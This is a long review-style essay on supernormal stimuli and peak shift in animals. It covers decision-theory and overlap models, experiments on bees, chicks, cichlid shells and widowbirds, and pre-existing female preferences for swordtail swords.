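A bias can also persist because it comes with something useful. *A small, computationally flexible network produces the phenotypic diversity of song recognition* gives an example from a model of the circuit that crickets use to recognise songs. Cricket songs consist of pulses of sound separated by pauses. In the species *Gryllus bimaculatus*, some neurons respond less to long-lasting tones, probably because this saves energy or helps the cricket cope with changes in loudness. As a side effect, the circuit favours songs in which sound fills a small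 share of the time. Removing the bias by weakening this suppression could make the circuit use more energy or work less reliably, so selection might keep the bias even if it sometimes led females to a worse mate.

Katydids, relatives of crickets, seem to lack this bias. Some respond to pauses of a particular length, which is difficult for a circuit that always favours less sound. They may have weaker suppression or a different kind of circuit. This suggests that a bias can be built into one nervous system without being inevitable in all of them, a weaker claim than the one Enquist and Arak made in 1993.

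This claim is also easier to test. The cricket model specifies which part of the circuit causes the bias and predicts the bias's direction, so an experimenter could measure suppression in related species and check whether the bias is weaker where suppression is weaker. Nobody has identified a comparable cause for the gull chicks' preference for stripes or the plovers' preference for a white egg. The jewel beetles' attraction to beer bottles is poor evidence of what selection would do, because the bottles have been in their habitat for too few generations. Even if males lose many matings because of the bottles, selection could act only if males differed in how readily they mistook glass for a female, and nobody has looked for such differences.

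## Third explanation: exaggeration was safe or profitable

According to the third explanation, a well-adapted receiver should have this bias, given the mistakes it could make and the consequences of each. A plover that prefers a white egg looks badly adapted only because an experimenter has put one in front of it.

### Costly errors on one side only

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that the preference evolved because mistakes in one direction were more harmful than mistakes in the other. A bird whose eggs are 6 cm long, for example, often comes across slightly shorter objects. Some are stones and others are poor eggs that are less likely to hatch, so a bird that favours short objects loses chicks. It hardly ever comes across longer objects, so favouring those does no harm. Selection therefore shifts the response away from short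 objects, with no opposing pressure.

How far the response shifts depends on the shape of its curve. Suppose the bird responds most to one length, and its response falls off on either side along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm. Eggs of 6 cm and stones of 5 cm are equally common, and accepting an egg brings a benefit of 1 while accepting a stone brings a loss of 0.6. The bird's net benefit is 0.52 if it responds most to 6 cm, and reaches its maximum of 0.58 if it responds most to 6.6 cm. At 8 cm the net benefit drops to 0.33 because the bird neglects too many of its own eggs.

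So with a bell-shaped response, the preference for long objects is limited even though the bird never meets an 8 cm object, because responding more to long objects means responding less to its own eggs. Staddon's argument that nothing limits this preference holds only if the bird can avoid that trade-off. A logistic rule would allow this, because its response levels off instead of falling.

### The best choice when two categories overlap

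Lynn and colleagues developed a similar argument about learned preferences using signal detection theory, the mathematics of choosing a response when an observer can't be sure which of two things it has met. A bee looking for nectar can land on a worthless flower (a false alarm) or fly past a good one (a missed detection). If the colours of the two kinds of flower overlap, no rule will avoid both mistakes.

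For example, suppose flowers with nectar have an average hue of 120 degrees on a colour wheel, and flowers with salt water average 140. To people, the lower numbers look yellower and the higher ones bluer. Both kinds are equally common, and their hues vary with a standard deviation of 10. Nectar is worth 1 to the bee, salt water costs 3, and flying past is worth 0. The odds that a flower of hue *x* holds nectar are then:

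odds = exp[(130 − *x*) / 5]

At 120 the odds are about 7 to 1 in favor of nectar, and a landing is worth 0.52 on average. At 110 they are 55 to 1, and a landing is worth 0.93. A bee that can see both flowers should choose the yellower one, at 110, even though most nectar flowers are closer to 120.

On these assumptions a landing becomes more valuable the yellower the flower, without limit, whereas peak shift in real animals is limited. One way to get a limit is to add other flowers, worth nothing, spread thinly over every hue. If *a*(*x*), *b*(*x*) and *u* are the densities of nectar, salt-water and other flowers at a given hue, and *c* is the cost of salt water, the average value of a landing is:

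*V*(*x*) = [*a*(*x*) − *c* · *b*(*x*)] / [*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *u*]

With the peak of *a* set to 1 and *u* to 0.05, the best hue is 108. Very yellow flowers are no longer attractive, because most of them are of some other kind. The table gives the best hue under different conditions and the hue above which landing results in a net loss.

| Conditions | Landing stops paying above | Best hue |
|---|---|---|
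| Salt water costs 1, both kinds equally common | 130.0 | 110 |
| Salt water costs 3, both kinds equally common | 124.5 | 108 |
| Salt water costs 3, salt-water flowers three times as common | 119.0 | 105 |
| As in the row above, but hues vary half as much | 127.3 | 119 |

The preference moves further from 140 when penalties are harsher or when salt-water flowers are more common. In the third row, the bee does best by refusing even an average nectar flower. Reducing the overlap nearly eliminates the shift.

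### Bumblebees and uncertain flowers

Lynn and colleagues tested their account on bumblebees foraging among artificial flowers, some of which mimicked the rewarding kind. They varied how common the flowers were, how their colours were distributed and how much reward a visit gave. These changes led the bees to prefer new colours that carried less risk of a mistake. *Flowers help bees cope with uncertainty* (Leonard, Dornhaus and Papaj, 2011) reports that the shift in preference was larger when the colour of the rewarded flowers varied more.

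Spence's gradients could also produce that last result, since a wider range of rewarded colours would flatten the top of the excitation curve. But Lynn and colleagues addressed a different question, which was why an animal might benefit from the outcome of the kind of process Spence described.

Leonard and colleagues tried to reduce bees' uncertainty without changing the colours. They trained bees with 18 rewarding flowers of hue 120 and 18 unrewarding flowers of hue 140. Half of the rewarding flowers held sugar water, half of the unrewarding flowers held salt water, and the rest held plain water. For one group, the two colours also had different scents, clove and peppermint. Each bee's training ended when eight of its last ten landings were on the rewarding colour.

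The scented group reached this standard after an average of 38 landings, compared with 47 for the unscented group. The bees then faced nine hues, from 80 to 160, with plain water in every flower. In the scented group's test, each hue came with both scents equally often, so the bees could not use scent to choose a colour. The shift was smaller in this group, as the account predicts if scent makes bees more certain about colour. An inborn taste for yellower flowers can't explain the shift, because untrained bees landed most often on the bluest hue.

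But the scented bees also learned faster, so they probably made fewer mistakes while learning. Terrace's pigeons showed no peak shift when they learned almost without mistakes. The bees' smaller shift could therefore reflect less experience of salt and plain water at the wrong flower, even if they were no more certain of the colours. Giving both groups the same number of unrewarded landings would help to separate these explanations.

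The evidence on frequency is mixed. Russell, Kikuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry*, tested bees on real flowers of a begonia whose female flowers offer no pollen but resemble the male flowers, which do. Signal detection theory implies that bees should become choosier as the mimics become more common. But changing the proportions made only a marginal difference, even for experienced bees. The bees may have learned to tell the two apart so well that the proportions hardly mattered. If so, the theory applies less often than expected.

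### Chicks and the perceptual ruler

Baddeley and colleagues proposed that an animal also has to learn how much each colour varies, which the example so far has assumed the bee knows. They trained poultry chicks to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one, and analysed the chicks' choices as Bayesian inference, in which a chick that sees a new colour combines prior expectations with evidence to estimate the probability that it belongs with the rewarded one.

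This helps to explain why chicks trained to discriminate between two similar colours showed a smaller peak shift than chicks trained with two more distinct colours. If the chicks' expectations about variation had stayed the same, a closer unrewarded colour should have increased the shift.

The flower example shows how learning about variation can reverse the prediction. Suppose the salt-water flowers move from 140 to 130, while the penalty for salt water stays at 3 and the two kinds remain equally common. If the bee still expects a spread of 10, its best hue moves from 108 to 101, a larger shift. If it learns that small differences matter and expects a spread of 5, its best hue is 114, a smaller shift than the original one. Baddeley and colleagues describe this as a "perceptual ruler" whose scale is set by experience.

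In another experiment that fits the idea, they found a similar effect along a colour axis at right angles to the one separating the two training colours. An inhibition curve of fixed width around the unrewarded colour would not obviously produce that, whereas a finer scale for judging colour differences could affect every direction. They also found that further experience quickly changed how chicks generalized.

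Still, Hanson's pigeons shifted more when the unrewarded colour was closer to the rewarded one, while the chicks shifted less and the bumblebees of Strang and Muth stopped shifting. A Bayesian model can reproduce either pattern, depending on how much the expected spread shrinks, so neither pattern tests the model well until someone measures the spread separately.

Scholtyssek, Osorio and Baddeley (2016), in *Color generalization across hue and saturation in chicks*, estimated how far a colour had to be from a rewarded one before chicks treated it as different. They trained chicks on two colours separated by four of the smallest differences a chick can see, then recorded how often the birds chose those colours and two in between. The estimated distance was the same whether the colours differed in hue or in saturation. But the curve they fitted to these choices always peaks at the rewarded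 colour, so this version of the model can't produce peak shift. To test the explanation, researchers would have to use the estimated distance to predict choices beyond the rewarded colour.

Chicks do not always extrapolate beyond the colours they have learned. In *Colour categorization by domestic chicks*, Jones, Osorio and Baddeley rewarded chicks for two colours, such as red and greenish yellow. The birds accepted colours in between but did not extend their preference beyond the two. This makes sense in decision-theory terms, because a chick rewarded for both colours has no reason to think a more extreme one is a safer choice.

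Bayesian models can also include expectations that an animal has from birth. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) exposed newly hatched chicks to an artificial companion of one colour, without rewarding them. The chicks' responses to other colours were lopsided, and they sometimes preferred an unfamiliar colour. Wang and colleagues interpret this as generalization guided by inherited expectations. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why natural selection produced those expectations or whether they were ever useful.

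### When larger really is better

Selection can directly favour a preference for the large end of a natural range, even when there are no stones or other wrong objects at the small end. A male stickleback that courts the female with the most swollen belly probably gets more eggs to fertilize, and Gwynne suggested the same about jewel beetles. A bird that can't look after all its eggs equally might also do well to favour the larger ones, if those produce stronger chicks.

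Empty snail shells are a useful test because, unlike a parasite or suitor, a shell gains nothing from being chosen. *Neolamprologus multifasciatus*, a small fish from Lake Tanganyika, shelters and lays its eggs in them. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) scanned a natural shell and printed altered copies. They gave each fish seven copies, ranging from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above, and returned 20 hours later to see which it had chosen. They tested most fish four times.

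The fish preferred intact shells that were enlarged, lengthened or had wider openings, and this preference did not weaken for the largest shells. A longer shell may let a fish retreat further from a predator, and a wider opening may help it get oxygen to its eggs. Bose and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a slightly exaggerated shell outweighs the disadvantage of one that is too large, an argument close to Staddon's.

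The largest copies were close to the natural size range. Natural shells averaged 43.2 mm in length with a standard deviation of 5.8 mm, so the largest copy in the size test was about 60.6 mm long. The longest of the 113 wild shells that Bose and colleagues measured was 60.0 mm. The lengthened copies were less natural, because wild shells keep nearly the same proportions as they grow. The captive fish were also unusually big. The males averaged 36.5 mm, while wild males rarely grow beyond 30 mm, so some of the preference for roomier shells may have been a sensible response to their own size.

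### Direction, distance and what selection never tested

The third explanation is good at predicting the direction of a preference. For male green bottle flies, the wrong objects are at the fast end of the scale, so the males should not prefer ever faster flashes, and they didn't. *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (2013) cites a review by Ryan and Keddy-Hector which found that when females prefer sounds that differ from the average male's, they usually prefer more of some feature rather than less. One possible reason is that females lose less by choosing exaggerated males. Another is that larger signals are more effective, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that safety or profit was responsible.

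The direction of a preference is also easy to explain after the fact. It is easy to think of a benefit in preferring large eggs or fertile females, but much harder to say what a gull gains by preferring green eggs to brown. A gull chick's attraction to white stripes makes sense as a benefit only if the chick is looking for worms. A convincing test would first measure what an animal loses by erring in each direction, then predict the preference from those losses.

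Preferences for objects far outside the natural range are harder to explain. In the flower example, the best hue was 12 degrees from the average nectar flower when the penalty for salt water was 3. Making the other flowers a hundred times rarer moves the best hue only another 10 degrees, to 98. The preference would continue without limit only if the bee behaved as though every very yellow flower held either nectar or salt water. Decision theory therefore explains a moderate shift well, but explaining why an oystercatcher chooses an egg too large to cover requires a further assumption about how the bird treats objects it has never encountered.

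Explaining the preference by a direct benefit has the same limitation. If no bird ever met a 12 cm egg, selection cannot have favoured a preference that extends to 12 cm over one that stops at 7 cm. The preference may still extend that far because the bird uses a simple rule, or because extending a trend is a good guess under uncertainty.

Here the second and third explanations nearly merge. Staddon held that nothing selects against a strong response in the safe direction, and a strong response that persists because it is never tested is a hidden preference. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (2019) notes a similar overlap in the literature on beauty, where one theory treats aesthetic preferences as adaptive because they reflect efficient processing, yet the preferences it describes strongly resemble the "inevitable" biases of Enquist and Arak's networks.

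*Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks* reports that females from a population of small fish preferred larger males from a different population. Large males may once have been better fathers, or the females' way of recognizing males may have happened to respond more to size, and the females' choice is consistent with both explanations.

The explanations still differ over what first caused the preference. If costs or benefits did, related species that face the same risks should have preferences in the same direction. Within a species, if the preference results from avoiding short stones, the birds that most strongly prefer overlong eggs should also make fewer mistakes with those stones.

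Begonias show that the preferred side is not always safe. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced bumblebees favoured female flowers, which had no pollen, over male flowers, which did, but they rapidly learned to avoid the female ones. Quick learning may partly explain why such a bias survives, since selection against a preference that wastes only a bee's first few visits is weak.

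## Whether inborn supernormality and learned peak shift are one phenomenon

The gull chicks' inborn preference for a striped red rod, which ethologists call supernormal, may be the same phenomenon as the learned preference of Hanson's pigeons, which psychologists call peak shift.

If inborn supernormality and learned peak shift are one phenomenon, peak shift can explain inborn preferences too, with natural selection in place of the trainer. Biologists could then use trained animals to study how exaggerated signals evolve. If they are separate phenomena, Hanson's results with trained pigeons tell us little about the inborn preferences of gulls. The evidence that the two produce similar response curves is much stronger than the evidence that they have the same cause.

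### The case for one phenomenon

In a 2003 review, Ghirlanda and Enquist gathered a century of data from ethology and psychology, two fields that had mostly ignored each other. The two curve shapes described earlier appeared in both inherited and learned responses. The animals included insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, which responded to light, sound and other stimuli while feeding, drinking or finding their way. Ghirlanda and Enquist concluded that peak shift and supernormality do not differ in principle, and that both arise when the effects of positive and negative stimuli interfere with each other.

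They also found that a Gaussian curve, which has a rounded top, fits responses to colour, pitch and similar scales better than an exponential curve, which comes to a point. If Spence's excitation and inhibition curves were exponentials of equal width, and inhibition was no stronger than excitation, subtracting inhibition from excitation would leave the peak exactly at S+, so there would be no peak shift. The peak can only move if the excitation curve is nearly flat at the top.

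Similar curves can still have different origins. The review suggests that generalization may be so uniform because nervous systems share some general properties, or because there are few good ways to cope with unfamiliar stimuli. If the second reason is right, learning and natural selection could produce the same curve independently, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar fins. Researchers have evidence about the cause in trained animals because they have moved S− and seen the preference change, but for inherited responses they usually have to guess what the animal's ancestors needed to reject.

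### Why loudness and colour give different curves

Animals often respond more to a sound louder than the familiar one. No measure of similarity can explain this by itself, because nothing is more similar to the familiar sound than the familiar sound itself.

In their 1999 paper, Ghirlanda and Enquist replaced similarity with overlap, the sum of multiplied receptor activities from the earlier example of two lights. It is related to distance as follows:

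overlap(*a*, *b*) = ½ (|*a*|² + |*b*|² − distance²)

Here |*a*| and |*b*| are the intensities of the two stimuli. Distance still reduces the overlap, but intensity adds to it, so a stimulus can gain more from being brighter than it loses from being different. To rank new stimuli, Ghirlanda and Enquist subtract one overlap from another:

index(*s*) = overlap(*s*, S+) − overlap(*s*, S−)

Suppose a single receptor becomes more active as a sound gets louder. The index is then the receptor's activity for the new sound, multiplied by its activity for S+ minus its activity for S−. The index keeps rising as the new sound gets louder if S+ is louder than S−, and as it gets softer if S+ is the quieter of the two. The preference is therefore open-ended within the receptor's range, and its direction depends on S−.

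Silence can serve as the S− for loudness because it lies at the bottom of the scale. An animal trained to respond to a sound but not to silence should therefore prefer louder sounds, even if it has never had to reject a softer one. For pitch, silence makes no difference because it overlaps equally with every tone. All the tones are about equally intense, so the formula gives the greatest overlap at S+ itself, where the distance is zero. This is why training without an S− on the scale produces no peak shift for pitch or colour.

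An S− on the scale moves the peak only a short distance. Suppose receptors are tuned to different wavelengths, so that the overlap between two colours follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm. With S+ at 550 nm, an S− at 590 nm moves the peak by 1 nm, one at 560 nm by 10 nm, and one at 555 nm by 13 nm. The preference is bounded, because the shift never exceeds 15 nm however close S− comes to S+. The calculation is the same as Spence's with equal curves, except that he had to assume the bell shape and here it follows from the tuning of the receptors.

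Whether a preference is open-ended or bounded does not strictly depend on the total amount of stimulation. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a test with two white lamps. Suppose the left lamp is at 2 and the right at 4 in S+, and these values are swapped in S−. The index is twice the right lamp's brightness minus twice the left's, so it is 4 for S+ and 8 when the left lamp is at 1 and the right at 5. The overlap model therefore predicts that the animal will prefer 1 and 5 to the combination that earned it food, although the total light is the same. A response that peaked at S+ would be evidence against the model.

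The plovers' white egg, with its heightened contrast, resembles this test. *Visual contrast and color in rapid learning* describes an earlier experiment in which week-old chicks learned to find food in patterned containers. When the same chicks met new patterns, they still preferred the familiar colour, but they preferred higher contrast than they had been trained with.

### Eggs, wingbeats, sounds and colours

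The model makes a prediction about any scale once it is clear how the scale affects the receptors.

| Scale | Effect of a higher value on the receptors | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Excites the same ones more | Preference continues past S+, away from S− | Rats responded more towards the rewarded loudness, whether it was the louder or the quieter |
| Colour (wavelength) | Excites some more and others less | Small shift, then a decline | Hanson's pigeons shifted by about 10 nm |
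| Egg size | Excites more of them | Rise or plateau | Herring gulls retrieved larger dummies more readily, up to twice the normal length |
| Flicker rate | Excites them more often | Rise until the flashes blur | Fritillaries preferred ever faster flutter up to a limit, but green bottle flies did not |

The gulls' preferences for egg colour and brightness also fit the model fairly well. They liked green best and liked colours less towards either end of the spectrum, as expected of a bounded preference. Ghirlanda and Enquist note that, with grey dummies, the gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two shades, except that they did not reliably prefer white. Male grayling butterflies instead chased darker dummies more. The model allows for a preference in either direction. For instance, if the male sees a passing butterfly against a bright sky, the sky could be the S−, and a darker dummy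 would differ from it more.

The preference for larger eggs is harder for the model to explain. If a gull always saw its egg from the same place, the receptors just outside the egg's outline would register bare ground for both S+ and S−, and so would have no influence on the index. The model would then predict no preference for a larger egg over a normal one. Gulls see their eggs from many distances and angles, which might spread the favourable influence to more receptors, but this would have to be added to the model and tested.

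The green bottle flies are a more serious difficulty because their preference peaked near the natural flash rate. If flash rate were a pure intensity dimension, adding rivals as another S− could not produce a peak, since the index would still rise or fall in a straight line. The flies may have nerve cells tuned to particular rates, which would make flicker more like colour for them. We can't tell from the physical scale alone whether flash rate works like intensity or like colour.

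The model also fails for tilted lines. Animals respond to them much as they do to colours, with a peak near the trained angle, yet lines at different angles overlap on the retina only near their centre. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest that the brain first combines signals from neighbouring receptors. This is reasonable, but predictions then require knowledge of later processing as well as of the sense organs.

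### Reasons to keep them apart

The most obvious difference is that a naive gull chick has never encountered an S−. Ghirlanda and Enquist can answer that its ancestors did, since their model concerns an animal's responses and not how it acquired them. This answer is legitimate, but it makes the explanation much harder to test, because a biologist can attribute almost any inborn preference to something that earlier generations had to avoid.

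Supernormal preferences also seem to extend to more extreme stimuli than learned preferences, which Livesey and McLaren note often fade for stimuli very different from S+. But this comparison is unfair, because much of the laboratory work used colours and tones, while ethologists often exaggerated size or contrast. Learned responses can also keep rising as a sound gets louder. A fair comparison would test a learned and an inherited response on the same scale.

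Rowe and Skelhorn's argument that peak shift can only modify existing traits is harder to answer, and the overlap model supports it. A feature that excites receptors that neither S+ nor S− excited adds nothing to either overlap, so it cannot make an object more attractive. If gull chicks inherited a preference for something new, peak shift did not produce it.

What counts as new is less clear. No gull has white stripes on its bill, but a herring gull's bill has a red patch against yellow, and many nerve cells in visual systems respond to edges. If a chick detects bills by their edges, three white rings on a red rod give it more of a familiar feature, but if it detects them by colour, the white is new. Rowe and Skelhorn's test therefore depends on which features the chick's nervous system detects, and these may differ from the ones a biologist would use to describe the rod.

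Inborn and learned preferences also differ in how easily experience can change them. Ten Cate and Rowe (2007), in *Biases in signal evolution*, distinguish biases that arise in sensory systems from those that arise from learning about signals, and argue that the two affect signal evolution differently. The distinction is best understood as a continuum of plasticity, ranging from biases built into the sense organs, which change only over generations, to biases that an animal acquires in a few trials and can lose just as fast.

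Many preferences fall between inborn and learned. Ross-Smith's chicks hatched with their preferences but quickly adjusted their pecking with experience. Male zebra finches learn what a mate looks like from their parents. *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences* (ten Cate and Verzijden, 2006) describes an experiment in which males raised by parents with painted beaks later chose among eight females with painted beaks. They sang more to females with the mother's beak colour, and more still to females with an exaggerated version of it. They sang less to females with the father's colour or an exaggerated version of that. Such a preference is learned, but during a single early period of life, and it may be hard to undo.

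Inborn and learned biases can also combine, so experimenters who find a shifted peak need to test untrained animals before attributing the shift to training. When chicks that have grown attached to a red object prefer a different red, they may have liked other colours before they became attached. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* reports that untrained chicks found the first red no more attractive than orange.

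The continuum describes how long a preference lasts, and preferences that last for different lengths of time could still have the same cause. Blocking is a stronger objection. An experimenter can reward an animal for responding to a light and a tone together, or reward it for responding to the light alone first and then to both. Animals trained either way respond equally to the pair, but those trained on the light first respond less to the tone alone, because learning about the light has blocked learning about the tone. Junglefowl chicks show the same effect when they become attached to a parent-like object.

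Ghirlanda and Enquist's model assumes that if two processes establish the same responses to familiar stimuli, they will also produce the same responses to new ones. They acknowledge that blocking is an exception. Phelps and Ryan's networks are another, because their responses to new calls depended on their history. Each exception involves two histories of the same type, either two courses of training or two courses of evolution. If those can lead to different responses, a course of training and a course of evolution could easily do so too.

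### Letting chickens choose the signal

Even if learned and inherited biases differ, learned ones might still be enough to exaggerate signals in nature. Jansson and Enquist (2005), in *Testing the receiver bias hypothesis empirically with ‘virtual evolution’*, tested this with chickens that chose between versions of a signal by pecking a computer screen. The computer kept the version a chicken preferred, changed it further in the direction the chicken had favoured, and showed the result to the next chicken, which stood for the next generation.

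Signals in separate experiments could vary in length, intensity or area. In all three, they became exaggerated well beyond what the birds needed to tell them apart from the alternative. *Evolution of signal form*, a thesis on experiments of the same design, adds that this happened even when exaggeration put the sender at a disadvantage. The bias was strongest for intensity, where it persisted through extensive training. This persistence fits the distinction between the two kinds of scale, because peak shift in Terrace's pigeons, which were trained with colours, disappeared after 60 sessions.

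An earlier version gave less consistent results. In *A method for simulating signal evolution using real animals*, hens chose among several rewarded patterns, which changed in response to their choices. In one experiment, the rewarded patterns gradually became more different from the unrewarded one. A second, similar experiment was less conclusive, partly because of ceiling and floor effects, where responses are already so high or low that a preference is hard to detect.

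Step-by-step selection can turn a small preference into a large exaggeration, because each generation starts where the last one finished. This should work less well for colour. If S− stays at 560 nm in the earlier example and each generation's preferred colour becomes the next generation's S+, the signal moves 10 nm in the first generation, then 6, 4 and 3, because the shift shrinks as S+ gets further from S−. For loudness, nothing slows the process until the receptors reach their limit. On all of Jansson and Enquist's scales, more of the signal probably meant more stimulation. Repeating their experiment with colour would test the theory better, since the exaggeration should slow down on its own.

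The thesis's experiments support the claim that learned biases are enough to drive exaggeration. They don't show that a bias was inborn or that natural selection can create one. The chickens, as receivers, also had no reason to resist an exaggerated signal, because the experiments penalized only the sender.

Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2002), in *The evolution of signal form*, argue that senders won't evolve signals that are a burden to produce merely to help receivers learn faster, unless the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Otherwise, a sender with a clearer signal bears the burden, while its competitors get most of the benefit from what the receiver learns. Kamo and colleagues argue that receiver biases can overcome this problem, because a biased receiver gives the sender of an exaggerated signal an immediate advantage. They support this with simulations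 in which senders evolved alongside neural networks.

Real signals are more complicated than a bar on a screen. *Song discrimination learning in zebra finches induces highly divergent responses* (Verzijden, Etman and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments in which zebra finches learned to distinguish two artificial songs, while control birds learned only one. The birds showed peak shift when the songs differed in how many times an element was repeated, but not when they differed in the position of one odd element among repeated ones.

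More repetitions mean more sound, so the shift for repetition is what an intensity dimension would produce. The absence of a shift for position is harder to explain, because Hanson's pigeons showed one for colour, which is not an intensity dimension either. The birds that heard the songs may have treated each position as a separate category, with too little overlap between songs for a shift. Animals can therefore learn to tell signals apart without responding more strongly to an exaggerated version of the difference.

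Gamberale-Stille, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *Biased generalization of salient traits drives the evolution of warning signals*, found that chickens learning to avoid unprofitable prey showed a stronger generalization bias when the difference between prey was more noticeable. A theory of inherited preferences would need to predict the same pattern, with selection exaggerating the differences that stand out most to the receiver.

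### Natural selection as the trainer

In principle, natural selection can have the same effect as an S−, through the one-sided fitness losses that Staddon described, as long as the tendency to respond to the wrong object is partly inherited. The first and third explanations are therefore largely the same for inborn preferences, because a wrong object acts as an S− in evolution when responding to it reduces fitness.

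It is a separate question whether selection against responding to the wrong object would also push the preference past the right one. In Enquist and Arak's networks, such selection shaped responses to patterns that had never been part of the task, but the networks were very simple nervous systems. An artificial selection experiment could answer the question for real animals.

The experiment would need a species with short generations and an inborn response, such as a fish or insect that approaches a coloured object the first time it sees one. The experimenter would choose a target colour, say a green of 530 nm, and set up four kinds of breeding line:

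1. Breed from animals that approach the target but not a slightly bluer colour.
2. Breed from animals that approach the target but not a slightly yellower one.
3. Breed from animals that approach the target but not a blank screen.
4. Breed at random.

Each parent would be scored on the difference between its two responses, because selecting only for weak responses to S− could produce a timid line. Progress would depend on how heritable this score is. If 30% of the variation is inherited and the chosen parents score one standard deviation above average, the offspring should gain about 0.3 standard deviations per generation, or about three over ten generations if both figures hold steady.

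The experimenter would then raise offspring that had never seen any of the colours and test them across the whole range. If selection can produce a peak shift as training does, the first line's offspring should prefer a yellower green than the target, and the second line's a bluer one. The third and fourth lines would show any bias the species already had. If the first two lines discriminated well but still preferred the target, selection would have made them reject S− without producing a peak shift.

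The experiment would need several separate lines of each kind, because small breeding populations drift apart by chance. Comparing the lines would also help to test for hidden preferences. If all the lines bred against blue shifted towards yellow, but their responses to shape or movement changed in different directions, then S− would explain the shift in colour and chance would explain the other changes.

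A final group of animals from the random lines should receive ordinary discrimination training with the same colours. If the trained animals and the selected offspring preferred the same new colour, and their responses fell off equally fast beyond it, it would be hard to argue that peak shift and supernormality are different phenomena. The experimenter should then repeat the experiment with brightness, where both groups ought to show an open-ended preference. If training produced a bounded preference on a scale where selection produced an open-ended one, peak shift and supernormality would need separate explanations.

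## Exaggerated ornaments: whether the preference came before the trait

When Jansson and Enquist's chickens chose signals on a computer screen, the birds' bias came before the exaggerated signal. Biologists disagree about whether sexual ornaments, such as the long tails of some male birds, evolved in the same order. One view is that females already had the preference, so the first males to grow the ornament benefited. Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, calls this a pre-existing bias, meaning a preference that evolved before the male trait it favours and for reasons unconnected with that trait. If she is right, some ornaments are supernormal stimuli that evolved naturally, unlike the striped rod and the giant egg, which experimenters built.

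### Two rival explanations

The British geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930 that an ornament and the preference for it evolve together. Suppose half the males in a population have long tails. A fifth of the females mate only with long-tailed males, and the rest mate at random. The long-tailed males get 60% of the matings, and a third of those are with choosy females, while the short-tailed males get no matings with choosy females. Offspring that inherit a long tail from their father are therefore more likely than others to inherit the preference from their mother. As long tails spread, the preference spreads with them, which increases the advantage of long tails. Tail length and the preference can both keep increasing until the burden of a longer tail outweighs its mating advantage.

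The other rival explanation is that the ornament is a sign of quality. If only a healthy male can grow a long tail and still escape predators, a female who prefers long tails gets a healthier mate. She may benefit directly, for instance if he is better at feeding the young, or her offspring may inherit his health. Selection then favours the preference because the ornament indicates his health, so females would have no particular reason to prefer it before it existed.

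Either process could act on a pre-existing bias. Fisher's process has to begin with some females preferring long tails, and Basolo accepts that other kinds of selection can strengthen or alter a bias once males have the trait. She also points out that any of these processes could accidentally produce a preference for a trait that doesn't exist yet. Because a strong preference in a living species is compatible with all of these processes, biologists also need evidence of when the preference arose.

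### How to date a preference

Mating preferences leave no fossils. As *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* explains, biologists can only infer an ancestor's preferences by testing its living descendants. Basolo sets three conditions for concluding that a preference came first:

1. In a species whose males have the trait, females prefer it.
2. The common ancestor of the group lacked the trait.
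3. In a related species whose males lack the trait, and whose ancestors generally lacked it too, females still prefer it.

If all three conditions hold, the simplest history is that the preference arose once, in a shared ancestor, and the trait appeared later in one branch. This requires fewer changes than the same preference arising separately in each branch, and choosing the history with the fewest changes is called parsimony. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because males that lack the trait today may descend from ancestors that had it.

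An experiment on long-tailed widowbirds meets only the first condition. Males of this African species have tails about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson reported that he had cut the tails of some wild males in Kenya and glued the pieces to the tails of others, making them about 25 cm longer. As controls, he left some males' tails alone and cut others' tails and glued them back at their original length. The males with lengthened tails then gained the most new nests in their territories, which means more females had settled with them.

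These females preferred exaggerated tails to real, normal ones, a comparison that Magnus never made with his fritillaries. But their species already had long tails, so the result does not show whether the preference or the long tails came first. Fisher's process could have led females to prefer even longer tails after the difficulty of flying with them had stopped tails from evolving any longer. Females who judge a male's health by his tail would also favour the longest one available.

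A better test uses a relative with a short tail. In 2002 Pryke and Andersson lengthened the short tails of male red-shouldered widowbirds, and females again favoured the males with lengthened tails. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, lists this among the evidence that males exploit older biases, but not among the few cases where a family tree places the preference before the trait.

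### Swords for fish that have none

The best-known of those few cases concerns *Xiphophorus*, a genus of small freshwater fish from Mexico and Central America. Male swordtails have a sword, a coloured extension of the lower edge of the tail fin with black borders, which can be as long as the body. Platyfish belong to the same genus but have no sword. Basolo (1990) reported in *Female Preference Predates the Evolution of the Sword in Swordtail Fish* that female platyfish preferred males of their own species with artificial swords.

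She tested females with pairs of males, surgically attaching a yellow sword with black stripes to one male and a clear extension of the same length to the other. The clear extension controlled for the surgery and for any effect on swimming. In each of two platyfish species, all six females preferred the male with the coloured sword. Chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time in each species. Female green swordtails, whose males have real swords, preferred males with longer swords.

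The argument from platyfish depends on the family tree. Older trees, based mainly on anatomy, placed the origin of the sword after swordtails had separated from platyfish. In 1994, Meyer and colleagues published a DNA-based tree that put the platyfish among the swordtails. *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies* (Kang, Schartl and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 stretches of DNA from all 26 known species and used a statistical reconstruction to estimate a probability of at least 92% that the ancestor of the whole genus had a sword and that platyfish lost theirs.

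If the ancestors of platyfish had swords, female platyfish may have kept a preference from that time. Phelps, Ryan and Rand found a similar leftover preference in their neural networks for recognising frog calls.

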